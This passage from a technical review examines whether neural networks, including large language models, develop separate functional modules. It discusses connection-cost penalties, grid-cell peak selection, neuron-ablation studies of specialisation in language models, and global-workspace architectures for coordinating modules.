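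A connection cost can also create structural modules that have no matching functions. Clune and colleagues gave some networks a task with no natural parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on. The cost still raised Q, though to a lower level than on the original task. A high Q in a network with a connection cost may therefore result more from the cost than from the task.

### Penalising long connections during training

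The connections in an ordinary artificial network have no physical length, but an engineer can give every unit a position and penalise long connections. Liu, Gan and Tegmark did this in 2023 with brain-inspired modular training, which they used to make diagrams of small networks easier to interpret. The method penalises each weight according to the length of its connection and periodically swaps the positions of units to shorten the important connections. It revealed structure in networks trained on tasks such as learning mathematical formulae.

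Soligo and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning in 2025. They trained small networks to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding moving obstacles, or to reach the correct one of two keys. Their penalty was

λ Σ log[(d_ij − 0.95)|w_ij| + 1]

where w_ij is a weight, d_ij is the distance between the units it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Distances between neighbouring layers range from 1 to about 1.41, so the penalty multiplies a weight running straight across by 0.05 and one running along the longest diagonal by 0.46. The logarithm makes one large weight cheaper than two weights of half the size, which encourages the network to concentrate each computation in a few connections.

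As λ increased, the later layers separated first, while the first layer still shared inputs. At higher values, the obstacle-avoiding networks split completely into modules for different directions of movement. In the key task, both modules continued to use the input that identified the correct key because both needed it.

Soligo and colleagues then disabled individual modules by setting all their parameters to −50. In a three-dimensional version of the obstacle task, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a key-task network with a strong penalty, disabling one reduced up and down moves by 95%. The modules were less specialised in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling each module in turn cut moves along its axis by 91% and 42%.

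At the point where modules emerged, the average return (the success rate in these tasks) had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but by only 0.8% in the key task. The networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters. When Soligo and colleagues raised the penalty weight λ further, the networks gradually stopped using information about obstacles and relied only on information about the goal. Past a certain threshold, both sparsity and return collapsed, so too strong a penalty can destroy the function it was meant to separate.

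The same method produced only one module in a network that learned Pong, where the paddle moves along a single axis. This suggests that the penalty exposes divisions in the task instead of imposing a fixed number of modules. But these networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, and the tasks had unusually obvious divisions.

### Limited resources

Another approach is to build structural modules in advance and test when they take on different functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) connected two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each and showed each module a different handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on the digits and on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether it was odd or even.

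The experimenters set the proportion p of possible links between the modules that were present. With all the links inside each module in place, this fixes the structural modularity:

Q = (1 − p)/[2(1 + p)]

The maximum Q is 0.5, when there are no links between the modules. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 11% of the possible links, or roughly 70 of 625. Béna and Goodman found that specialisation was weak even above this level and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. With 1% of the possible links, for example, there would be about six connections and Q would be 0.49. A difference as small as that between 0.4 and 0.49 can therefore separate modules that share most of their work from modules that do not.

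Béna and Goodman measured specialisation with probes, with ablation and by correlating a module's activity across inputs that shared one digit. All three gave similar results, so the weak specialisation is less likely to be an artefact of one test.

Limited resources had a different effect when both modules could see both digits. Module size then mattered more than the number of links between modules. The modules began to specialise when they became too small for either to recognise both digits alone.

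The inputs also had to be separable. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one revealed a lot about the other. It increased when one module received digits and the other received letters. Specialisation also changed within a single run, depending on when inputs arrived and how much information the modules exchanged, so a module that looked specialised might look less so a few steps later.

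These results weaken the case that a divisible task is enough to produce modules, but the task still matters. Resource limits favored dividing the work between modules, and separable inputs made this possible. Large networks may have enough spare capacity to escape the pressure that small modules face, although enough capacity for one task may be too little when a network has to learn thousands.

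### Peak selection

Modules can also form without any task. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) describes a process called peak selection, in which a smoothly varying property produces groups with sharp borders.

*Acropora* corals are a simple example. They spawn once a year, a few days after a full moon, once the sea is warm enough. The date when the sea becomes warm enough changes gradually with latitude, but full moons come about a month apart. Corals across a wide band of latitudes therefore spawn at the same time, while those just beyond the band may spawn a month later.

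Khona and colleagues applied the idea to grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. These cells form modules along one axis of a brain region called the entorhinal cortex. The spacing between firing places is nearly constant within a module and jumps from one module to the next, even though many properties of the cells vary smoothly along the same axis.

The model starts with a sheet of neurons that inhibit their neighbours. This inhibition breaks uniform activity into evenly spaced bumps, and its range determines their spacing. If the range increases gradually along the sheet, the spacing also increases gradually, and no modules form. Khona and colleagues added a second local interaction, slightly wider than the first but with the same width d everywhere. The sheet split into a few modules, each much larger than the range of either interaction.

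The reason becomes clear when one considers how strongly each interaction favours different spatial frequencies. A higher frequency means more closely spaced bumps. The fixed interaction favours a series of narrow, evenly spaced frequencies, which are the same everywhere on the sheet. The graded interaction has one broad peak, which slides towards lower frequencies as its range increases. At each position n, the network settles on the frequency k with the highest combined score:

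k(n) = argmax_k [F(k) + G(k, n)]

Here F is the contribution of the fixed interaction and G is the contribution of the graded one. Suppose F has peaks at frequencies 3, 4 and 5, and the peak of G moves gradually from 5 to 3 along the sheet. The combined maximum stays close to 5 at first, then jumps to about 4, and later to about 3. Each stretch of the sheet with the same frequency is a module, and the jumps are the borders between modules.

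The number of modules depends on the range of the graded interaction at each end of the sheet, relative to d, and hardly at all on the size of the sheet. A larger sheet has larger modules, not more of them. The model also predicts the ratio between the spacings of neighbouring modules:

λ_m/λ_(m+1) = (m + 1 + φ/2π)/(m + φ/2π)

where m is a whole number that labels the module and φ depends on the shape of the fixed interaction. If φ is 0, successive ratios starting from m = 2 are 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4. In one animal, the measured spacings were 98.4, 65.0, 48.4 and 38.8 cm, giving ratios of 1.51, 1.34 and 1.25.

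The match is striking, but it involves only three ratios, and Khona and colleagues chose the value of φ that fitted best. They also report good matches in other animals. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* describes a rival model that produces modules by coupling layers of neurons. It predicts a constant ratio of about 1.7, which fits these measurements less well. *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells* is closer to peak selection, since it proposes that interactions between cells break a smooth gradient in their time constants into discrete groups.

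The simulated modules were also largely independent. When Khona and colleagues silenced one for 50 milliseconds, the others kept their patterns, and the silenced module recovered almost immediately. When all the modules received the same signal about the animal's speed and direction, each updated its pattern separately, even though the connections ran continuously across the borders between them. Someone looking for modules by searching for missing connections could therefore overlook these.

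Peak selection explains how separate modules can form, but not why one module would handle language and another arithmetic. The grid-cell modules all do the same kind of computation at different scales, and the researchers set the connection strengths by hand instead of training the network. *Self-organization of modular activity in immature cortical networks* reports that when researchers used light to stimulate living young cortex uniformly, local interactions turned the input into regularly spaced patches of activity. This supports one part of the mechanism, local competition as a source of patterns, but does not test the combination of a fixed and a graded interaction.

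That combination leads to two testable predictions. In MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, Khona points out that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly at the border between modules. And if different cells carry the two interactions, switching off the fixed one should preserve the grid patterns but make their spacing change smoothly along the axis.

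## Do large language models contain separate modules?

Language-model training doesn't normally penalise long connections or active neurons, so any modules in a large language model probably come from the variety of things it has to learn. Several experiments have found neurons that matter much more for some kinds of task than for others. They have also found many components that different tasks share, and the apparent separation depends heavily on how researchers divide the tasks and choose the neurons.

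### Four kinds of task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models divide their work as the human brain seems to. Neuroscientists have identified separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds. Han and colleagues put together 46 tasks in these four domains and gave them to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

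Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". In a social task, someone who has just won a competition feels joyful, and someone who has just lost feels sad. For each neuron in the model's MLPs, Han and colleagues calculated an attribution score:

a_i = (z_i − z_i′) × ∂m/∂z_i

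Here z_i is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, z_i′ is its activation on the alternative prompt, and m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two prompts and that difference affects the model's answer. For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

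The average overlap (intersection over union) was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Attribution only estimates a neuron's effect, so Han and colleagues also ran an ablation. They ran the model on one task but gave the top neurons for another task the activations they would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. All six models showed this pattern.

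| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on same-domain tasks | Accuracy lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

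Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the two ablation effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.074).

The overall average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations of tasks. Many of these tasks are closely similar, such as adding two numbers and adding three. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to about 19 points, which is still about eight times the loss on tasks from other domains.

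### The parts are not disjoint

An overlap of 3.0% is small, but it is far larger than chance would produce. Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons would overlap by only about 0.05%. For sets of 1,311 neurons, an overlap of 3.0% means about 76 shared neurons, compared with one or two by chance.

This baseline is probably too low, because the top neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and late layers. But even if every top neuron came from the same tenth of the network, the chance overlap would rise to only about 0.5%. Han and colleagues found six times that much, so different kinds of task do seem to share important neurons.

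The overlap within domains is also fairly low. For two tasks with 1,311 top neurons each, an overlap of 12.9% means they share about 300, so more than three quarters of each task's top neurons are not among the other's. Tasks in the same domain therefore seem to use somewhat different sets of neurons from a common pool rather than one fixed set.

The separation is sharpest among the few highest-scoring neurons. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons in all six models, but repeated the ablations only in Qwen2.5-32B. The ablation figures below weight each domain equally, and the chance column is calculated for random sets of the same size.

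| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap by chance | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

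Ablating the top 5% of neurons for one domain lowers scores in the other domains by an average of 16.6 points. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of the convergence. But the ablations also become less selective, so the neurons further down the ranking seem to be less specialised.

### Could the prompts explain the pattern?

Prompts for tasks in the same domain tend to contain similar words, such as words for objects and materials in physical tasks, or for people and feelings in social tasks. Han and colleagues therefore checked whether similarity between the prompts could produce the same four groups.

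They measured similarity in four ways, from simple word counts to SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of sentences as vectors. They then used each measure to sort the tasks into four clusters and compared the clusters with the domains. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, neuron overlap scored 0.78, SBERT scored 0.39, and the other measures scored lower.

Belonging to the same domain also predicted greater neuron overlap after adjusting for prompt similarity. The standardised coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with the three cruder measures of similarity, but only 0.14 with SBERT. A better measure of meaning might reduce the coefficient further.

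The format of the tasks could matter too, as shared inputs and outputs did in Csordás and colleagues' networks. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. The arithmetic tasks are some evidence against format mattering here, since problems written in digits used the same neurons as those written in words.

As a further control, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse than that on the reasoning pairs because it tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts. Its neurons separated language from everything else but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

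The tasks and the method therefore don't produce all four groups automatically. But GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so the control can't separate the effects of ability and size. If a model barely responds to the difference between two prompts, a ranking of the neurons that respond to it may be mostly noise. A better test would be to follow one large model through training, before and after it learns each kind of task.

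### What the top neurons leave out

The attribution score is zero for any neuron with the same activation on both prompts, even if the model depends on that neuron. To choose between "is" and "are", a model has to recognise that "key" and "keys" are nouns, and the neurons that do this may respond equally to both. Many of the neurons that process a prompt could therefore be common to all 46 tasks without appearing in any of the sets.

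This may explain why interfering with the top language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point, even though every task was in text. Those neurons help the model choose the right form of a word, which is a much narrower function than understanding a sentence. The analysis also covers only MLP neurons and scores them at the last token of the prompt, so it can miss attention heads and processing at earlier tokens.

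The type of ablation also matters. Giving a neuron its activation from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead replaced the activations in Qwen2.5-32B with their averages, the same-domain loss was 6.2 points for language, 8.0 for formal reasoning, 1.8 for physical reasoning and 1.9 for social reasoning. These losses were still larger than those in other domains, but the model kept most of each ability. The top neurons help determine the answer, but they are a small part of what the model uses to reach it.

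So the experiment is good evidence of functional specialisation and some independence. It provides little evidence about locality, because Han and colleagues never tested whether a domain's neurons could perform their function without the rest of the network.

### Languages separate more cleanly than subjects

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found that whether a model seems modular depends on how finely researchers divide its training data. The study used three smaller models, with about 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One division separated English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The other separated exam questions, all in English, into four groups covering quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

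They measured each neuron's average activity M_d on each kind of text d and calculated the share of its activity that belonged to that kind:

σ_d = M_d / Σ_k M_k

A neuron with no preference among four kinds of text has a share of 25% for each. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60% for any group of subjects, but between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons did for the languages and code.

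Armstrong and colleagues then silenced the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each kind of text and compared the damage with that from silencing a random 2%. On text of the matching kind, the prediction loss rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models. Each additional nat means that the model's probability for the correct next token has typically fallen by a factor of about 2.7, so 3.37 nats is a factor of about 29. Silencing the Chinese neurons in the largest model raised its loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese, a factor of more than 5,000, but by only 0.013 nats on English.

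The results for subjects were very different. Averaged across subjects, silencing a subject's neurons did at most 2.4 times as much damage to performance on that subject as on the others in any model. Armstrong and colleagues call this flat, though a ratio of 2.4 could also be weak specialisation. A probe could still identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. The models evidently represented a question's subject without having a detachable part for each subject.

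The sets of neurons for different languages hardly overlapped, with an intersection over union below 0.3%, but this is weak evidence for modules. A neuron's four shares always add up to 100%, so an unusually high share for Spanish leaves less for Chinese. The method therefore almost guarantees that the sets will hardly overlap. The sets for subjects also hardly overlapped, at most 1.6%, even though removing those neurons had no clearly selective effect. In Han and colleagues' study, by contrast, one neuron could rank highly for any number of tasks.

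Armstrong and colleagues argue that modules form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so learning from Chinese text mainly changes weights the model doesn't need for English. Biology and physics questions share most of their grammar and much of their vocabulary, so learning from either changes many of the same weights.

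This is plausible, but the study didn't test it by training models on differently divided data. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were also concentrated in the final layers, where the model prepares its output. They may mainly produce Spanish or Chinese tokens, which would make them a module for writing a language more than for thinking in it.

The code neurons seem to have a broader role. Silencing them reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than silencing random neurons. Silencing the English neurons reduced accuracy by 13 points in one model and by little or nothing in the others. The test used only 150 problems, and one model did better with random neurons silenced than with none, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the effect of the code neurons appeared in all three models and agrees with Han and colleagues' finding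 that mathematics and code share many neurons.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Han and colleagues found separation among tasks written mostly in English, while Armstrong and colleagues found hardly any among English exam subjects. Much of the difference may come from what they compared. Biology and history questions have different topics, but a model may answer both by recalling a fact and matching it to one of the choices. Adding two numbers and judging how someone feels probably share fewer operations. A model could therefore have separate parts for different operations but not for different topics.

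Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by their average activity, while Han and colleagues selected them by their estimated effect on the answer. A neuron that is equally active on every subject but changes the answer only in physics would appear unspecialised by the first measure. Han and colleagues' attribution measure misses neurons that respond equally to both prompts.

The ratio of same-domain to cross-domain loss also depends on how many neurons are ablated. Han and colleagues' main result concerns the top 0.1%, while Armstrong and colleagues silenced 2%. When Han and colleagues interfered with 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the same-domain loss was 9 times the cross-domain loss. The ratio fell to 4.7 with 1% of neurons and 2.6 with 5%. The last figure is close to Armstrong and colleagues' maximum of 2.4 for subjects, although the two ratios come from different kinds of ablation.

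If modules form only where the training data used different tokens, the grammar tasks in Han and colleagues' study should not separate from the physical and social tasks, because all of them use everyday English. But the top language neurons were the most selective of the four groups, so the words "and only where" seem too strong, unless the separation depends on model size. Applying both methods to both sets of tasks in the same models would settle much of this disagreement.

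### Does grammar have its own circuit?

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits instead of individual neurons. A circuit is a small part of a network that can perform a task by itself. They tested a circuit by replacing the signals outside it with signals from a prompt that called for a different answer, and checking whether the model still behaved as before.

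Researchers studied five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters on ten tasks. Five tasks involved the form of language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and five used language for something else, such as tracking which object is in which box. Each circuit was a set of connections among attention heads and MLPs that had to recover at least 85% of the model's performance. Verb agreement needed an average of 0.7% of the connections, while a task about the colours of objects needed 3%.

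If the models had a single language module, the circuits for the formal tasks should have overlapped heavily. Their median intersection over union was only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are nearly the same task.

However, every circuit included every MLP in the model, and most of the connections they all shared ran between MLPs. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". It extends from the early layers to the late ones, so the circuits share more than a first stage that processes the words before separate modules take over. This analysis treats each MLP as a single component, so different tasks might still use different neurons within the same MLP.

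The picture changed when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. They scored the result as

F = (m_C − m_0)/(m − m_0)

where m is the performance of the whole model, m_C is its performance when only the circuit receives the correct signals, and m_0 is its performance when nothing does. A score of 1 means that the circuit does the other task as well as the whole model.

The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. The medians were 0.01 and 0.05 when a circuit from one category ran a task from the other. Clustering the tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks in one group. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

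This supports a distinction between grammar and other uses of language, but a score of 0.11 means that a typical circuit for one formal task recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. Nothing here resembles a grammar module that would work alone. Tasks within narrower categories may share more components. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues looked for the units most responsive to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different types of agreement use the same ones.

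### Localisers from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity while the person reads sentences with its activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues did the same with language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025), using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to made-up words, and ablated them in ten models.

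Ablating the top 1% of units destroyed the models' ability to write. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the sentence normally when the same number of random units were removed instead. Even ablating 0.125% of units noticeably lowered scores on grammar and language-understanding tests.

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablation gave evidence of specialised reasoning units in only three of ten models and of specialised social units in four.

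A follow-up with two of the same researchers found less support for separate modules. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the reasoning and social tests on 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Removing the units that responded most strongly did not harm performance significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did more harm than removing the most responsive ones. Units identified by the arithmetic comparison were also more important for the social tasks than those identified by the social comparison.

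These failures don't show that models lack reasoning modules, since the method may select the wrong units. The social comparison used only ten stories of each kind, and the arithmetic one used only addition and subtraction. Han and colleagues found much clearer separation with hundreds or thousands of prompts per task and a measure that accounts for a neuron's effect.

The positive result for language also has another possible explanation. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select these outliers, and disturbing them can ruin a model's performance on any task. The random units in the control would rarely include them.

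Another problem with treating these units as a module is that AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated units of the residual stream, which is more like disrupting a channel that the model's parts share than removing one of the parts. They also note that ablating the language units leaves a model unable to do any task presented in words. In people, damage to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. The language units may be necessary, but they are not independent of the rest of the model in the way the brain's language network seems to be.

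### Smaller groups and shared neurons

Modules might also cover much less than a whole domain such as language or physical reasoning. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that support the same computation, without specifying the computation in advance. It found thousands of groups, including ones for grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic.

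The paper tested whether groups of at most 128 neurons were both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Groups passed both tests within at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. This is good evidence that some computations are compact and reusable, but on about nine prompts in ten, no group passed. Passing within one layer also doesn't show that a group can work without the rest of the network.

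The number of modules can depend on the researcher's settings. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of a 3-billion-parameter model into either 10 or 20 groups. Going from 10 groups to 20 split the single writing group into separate groups for creative, formal and professional writing. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every setting, which suggests that those divisions are fairly stable. But the method can't establish that a model has exactly 10 or 20 modules.

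Some neurons don't seem to belong to any one module. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set that stays highly active across different tasks. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons from their analysis because removing neurons like these damages performance on everything. Excluding them is sensible when looking for specialists, but it will make the remaining neurons look more separate than the model as a whole.

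### Dragon Hatchling

All the models above are transformers, but other designs might develop clearer modules. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model built as a network of neurons that interact locally. Some connection strengths are fixed after training. Others change as the model reads and serve as its working memory. They increase when activity in one connected neuron is followed by activity in the other.

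Kosowski and colleagues report that the network of interactions between neurons in their model is highly modular. It also has a heavy-tailed degree distribution, meaning that a few neurons have far more connections than most. With between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, the model performed about as well on language and translation as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size trained on the same data. A modular network therefore doesn't seem to rule out competitive performance, at least at this scale.

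The graph's modularity is structural, so it is a different kind of evidence from the ablation results in transformers. Kosowski and colleagues also found individual connections that strengthened whenever the model processed a particular concept, but one connection is much smaller than a module. To show that the groups in the graph are functional modules, someone would have to find double dissociations between them.

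## How does a shared workspace coordinate specialist modules?

The groups of neurons that researchers have found in language models formed during training, but engineers can also build a network from separate modules and use training only to determine what each one does. These modules need a way to exchange information. In the first designs, they sent messages to each other. Later designs replaced the messages with a shared workspace, the limited common store described in global workspace theory.

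### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that many processes in the world are independent most of the time. Two balls move separately until they collide. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a state forward, can learn this separation only by setting most of its weights to zero. With six independent processes, it must zero five sixths of the connections between its units. Goyal and colleagues built the separation in by giving each module its own state and weights.

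At every step, the modules first compete for the input. Module k, with state h_k, receives

A_k = softmax(h_k W_k^q (X W^e)ᵀ/√d) X W^v

Here X lists the input elements plus an all-zero "null" element, the W matrices are learned, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. The module compares its query, h_k W_k^q, with a key for each element. The softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and the module receives the weighted average of the elements' values. The modules that put the least weight on the null element win, and the number of winners is fixed.

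The winning modules update their states using their own weights, while the losers keep their states unchanged. Each winner then reads from the other modules, including the losers, through a second round of attention. Picking the winners is centralized only in that it requires comparing all the scores. Each score depends on the module's own state and weights, whereas in a mixture of experts, the router computes the scores.

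In one test, a network had to reproduce a short sequence after a run of blank inputs. After training with 50 blanks, the modular network still had an error of 0.00 with 200 blanks. The error rose to 0.54 for a transformer and to at least 3.56 for an LSTM.

The advantage was less reliable when the networks had to classify handwritten digits, fed in pixel by pixel, at higher resolutions than in training. On images 19 pixels wide, a network with four of its six modules active at a time scored 73.4%, while the best of the other designs scored 54.2%. With five active it scored 43.1%, and with all six active it scored 56.2%. Performance on both tasks got worse when the researchers removed the messages between modules.

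### Fifty-six links or sixteen

In this design, any module may need to read from any other. Connecting eight modules directly takes 8 × 7 = 56 one-way links. With a workspace, each module needs only one link for writing and one for reading, for a total of 16. For n modules, the totals are n(n − 1) and 2n. These are equal for three modules, and the workspace needs fewer links for any larger number.

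The saving is smaller if the workspace has several slots, because the network must compare every module with every slot. Eight modules and four slots need 64 comparisons, 32 for writing and 32 for reading, which is more than the original 56. A workspace saves a lot of computation only when the modules far outnumber the slots. For example, 256 modules and eight slots need 4,096 comparisons instead of 65,280.

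A workspace also requires a common format, because every module that reads it must be able to use what the others write there. With private messages, a module can use a different code for each recipient.

### Writing and reading

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced the pairwise messages with a workspace M that has a few slots, each holding a vector. The modules first process their own inputs. They then compete to write:

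M̃ = softmax(M W_q (R W_e)ᵀ/√d) R W_v

R contains the states of the modules, one per row. Each slot produces a query from its current content, so what is already in the workspace affects what can enter it next. The weights for a slot add up to 1, so one module's weight can grow only if the others' weights shrink. If three modules have match scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a slot, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. In a stricter version, only the modules with the highest scores can write. If two are allowed, the weights become 73%, 27% and 0%.

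The new content doesn't simply overwrite the old. The network calculates an input gate I and a forget gate F, both between 0 and 1, and sets

M_new = I × tanh(M̃) + F × M_old

A slot can therefore hold on to something for many steps if its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0. Every module then reads from the updated slots, whether or not it was allowed to write:

h_k ← h_k + Σ_j s_kj m_j W_v′

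where m_j is the content of slot j and

s_kj = softmax_j[(h_k W_q′)(m_j W_e′)ᵀ/√d]

All modules read the same slots, but the weights s_kj depend on the reading module's state, so two modules can take different information from the same broadcast. After reading, each module updates its state again, and the cycle repeats at the next time step or, in a transformer, at the next layer.

One such cycle can combine information from many modules, because several may have written to the same slot. Applying ordinary attention twice per layer also allows this, but it worked substantially less well than the workspace when Goyal and colleagues tried it on questions about coloured shapes. Wiping the workspace at every layer made learning much slower, so its memory seems to matter as well as its limited size.

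### Does the bottleneck help?

In some of the experiments, the "modules" were the positions in a transformer, such as the patches of an image. Transformers with a workspace were faster than ordinary ones at learning to answer the questions about shapes and to recognise when three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. The positions share the same weights, so these results are evidence about the workspace as a channel but not about coordinating specialists.

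The gain was negligible on CATER, a task that involves tracking an object in a video while other objects sometimes cover it. The best workspace model located the object correctly 71.3% of the time and the ordinary transformer 70.8%, with reported variations of about 0.3 and 0.4 points. This was a weak test of a bottleneck because the workspace had eight slots for a sequence of only ten positions.

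The results for networks with separate modules are more informative. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to SCOFF, an earlier network whose modules exchanged messages in pairs, and trained the resulting network to predict the movement of bouncing balls. They measured how well it assigned different balls to different modules, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Communication | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
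|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| Workspace, 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| Workspace, 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| Workspace, 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| Workspace, 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| Workspace, 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

A workspace that is too small does worse than pairwise messages, and one that is too large loses most of the benefit. The best size presumably depends on the task, so an engineer would have to search for it.

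The workspace also seemed to encourage specialisation in a four-module network that generated images of handwritten digits. With pairwise messages, one module was active for every pixel. With a two-slot workspace, one module handled the central parts of the digits and two others covered different parts of the background. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that modules specialise when connections between them are scarce. But the only evidence for specialisation in the digit network is a map of when each module was active, without an ablation.

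Adding a workspace also improved the 2019 design's scores on Atari games. The researchers trained networks with ten modules on one game and then on another. Across 36 pairs of games, the median score was 1.13 times that of the pairwise version on the first game and 1.11 times on the second. A workspace also improved a four-module language model, especially when only two modules could write at a time, although the pairwise version had performed poorly.

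### Translating between separately trained modules

Modules that train together can develop a common format. An image network and a text network trained separately have no such format, so neither can use the other's vectors. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) proposed connecting such networks through a "global latent workspace". A latent space is the set of vectors a network uses to represent its inputs. The workspace is a latent space that the modules share, and each module has an encoder into it and a decoder back out.

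In one proposed design, attention determines which modules connect to the workspace. A representation of the current task produces a query, and a module connects if its key matches. A very strong or surprising input has a "master key" that matches any query, so a loud noise can enter the workspace during any task. The workspace then translates the new content into every module's format. It keeps these translations in its own internal copies, and only connected modules take them up. A movement plan can therefore be available to the motor module without causing a movement.

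The encoders and decoders could learn from matched examples, such as pictures with captions, but these are scarce for many pairs of modules. VanRullen and Kanai's main training method is cycle consistency, which translates something into another format and back and checks that it returns unchanged. For an image x, the aim is

d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) ≈ x

The encoder e_v maps the image's vector into the shared space, and d_t decodes it into the text format. Then e_t and d_v convert it back to the image format. This requires no caption, and it may work because concepts tend to have similar arrangements in different formats. In both French and Japanese, for instance, the word for "cat" should be close to the word for "dog" and far from the word for "machine".

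Cycle consistency alone can't identify the right translation. Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, give the example of matching the letters a, b and c with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. All six one-to-one matchings are perfectly cycle-consistent. If we also know that a goes with 1 and c with 3, only one matching remains.

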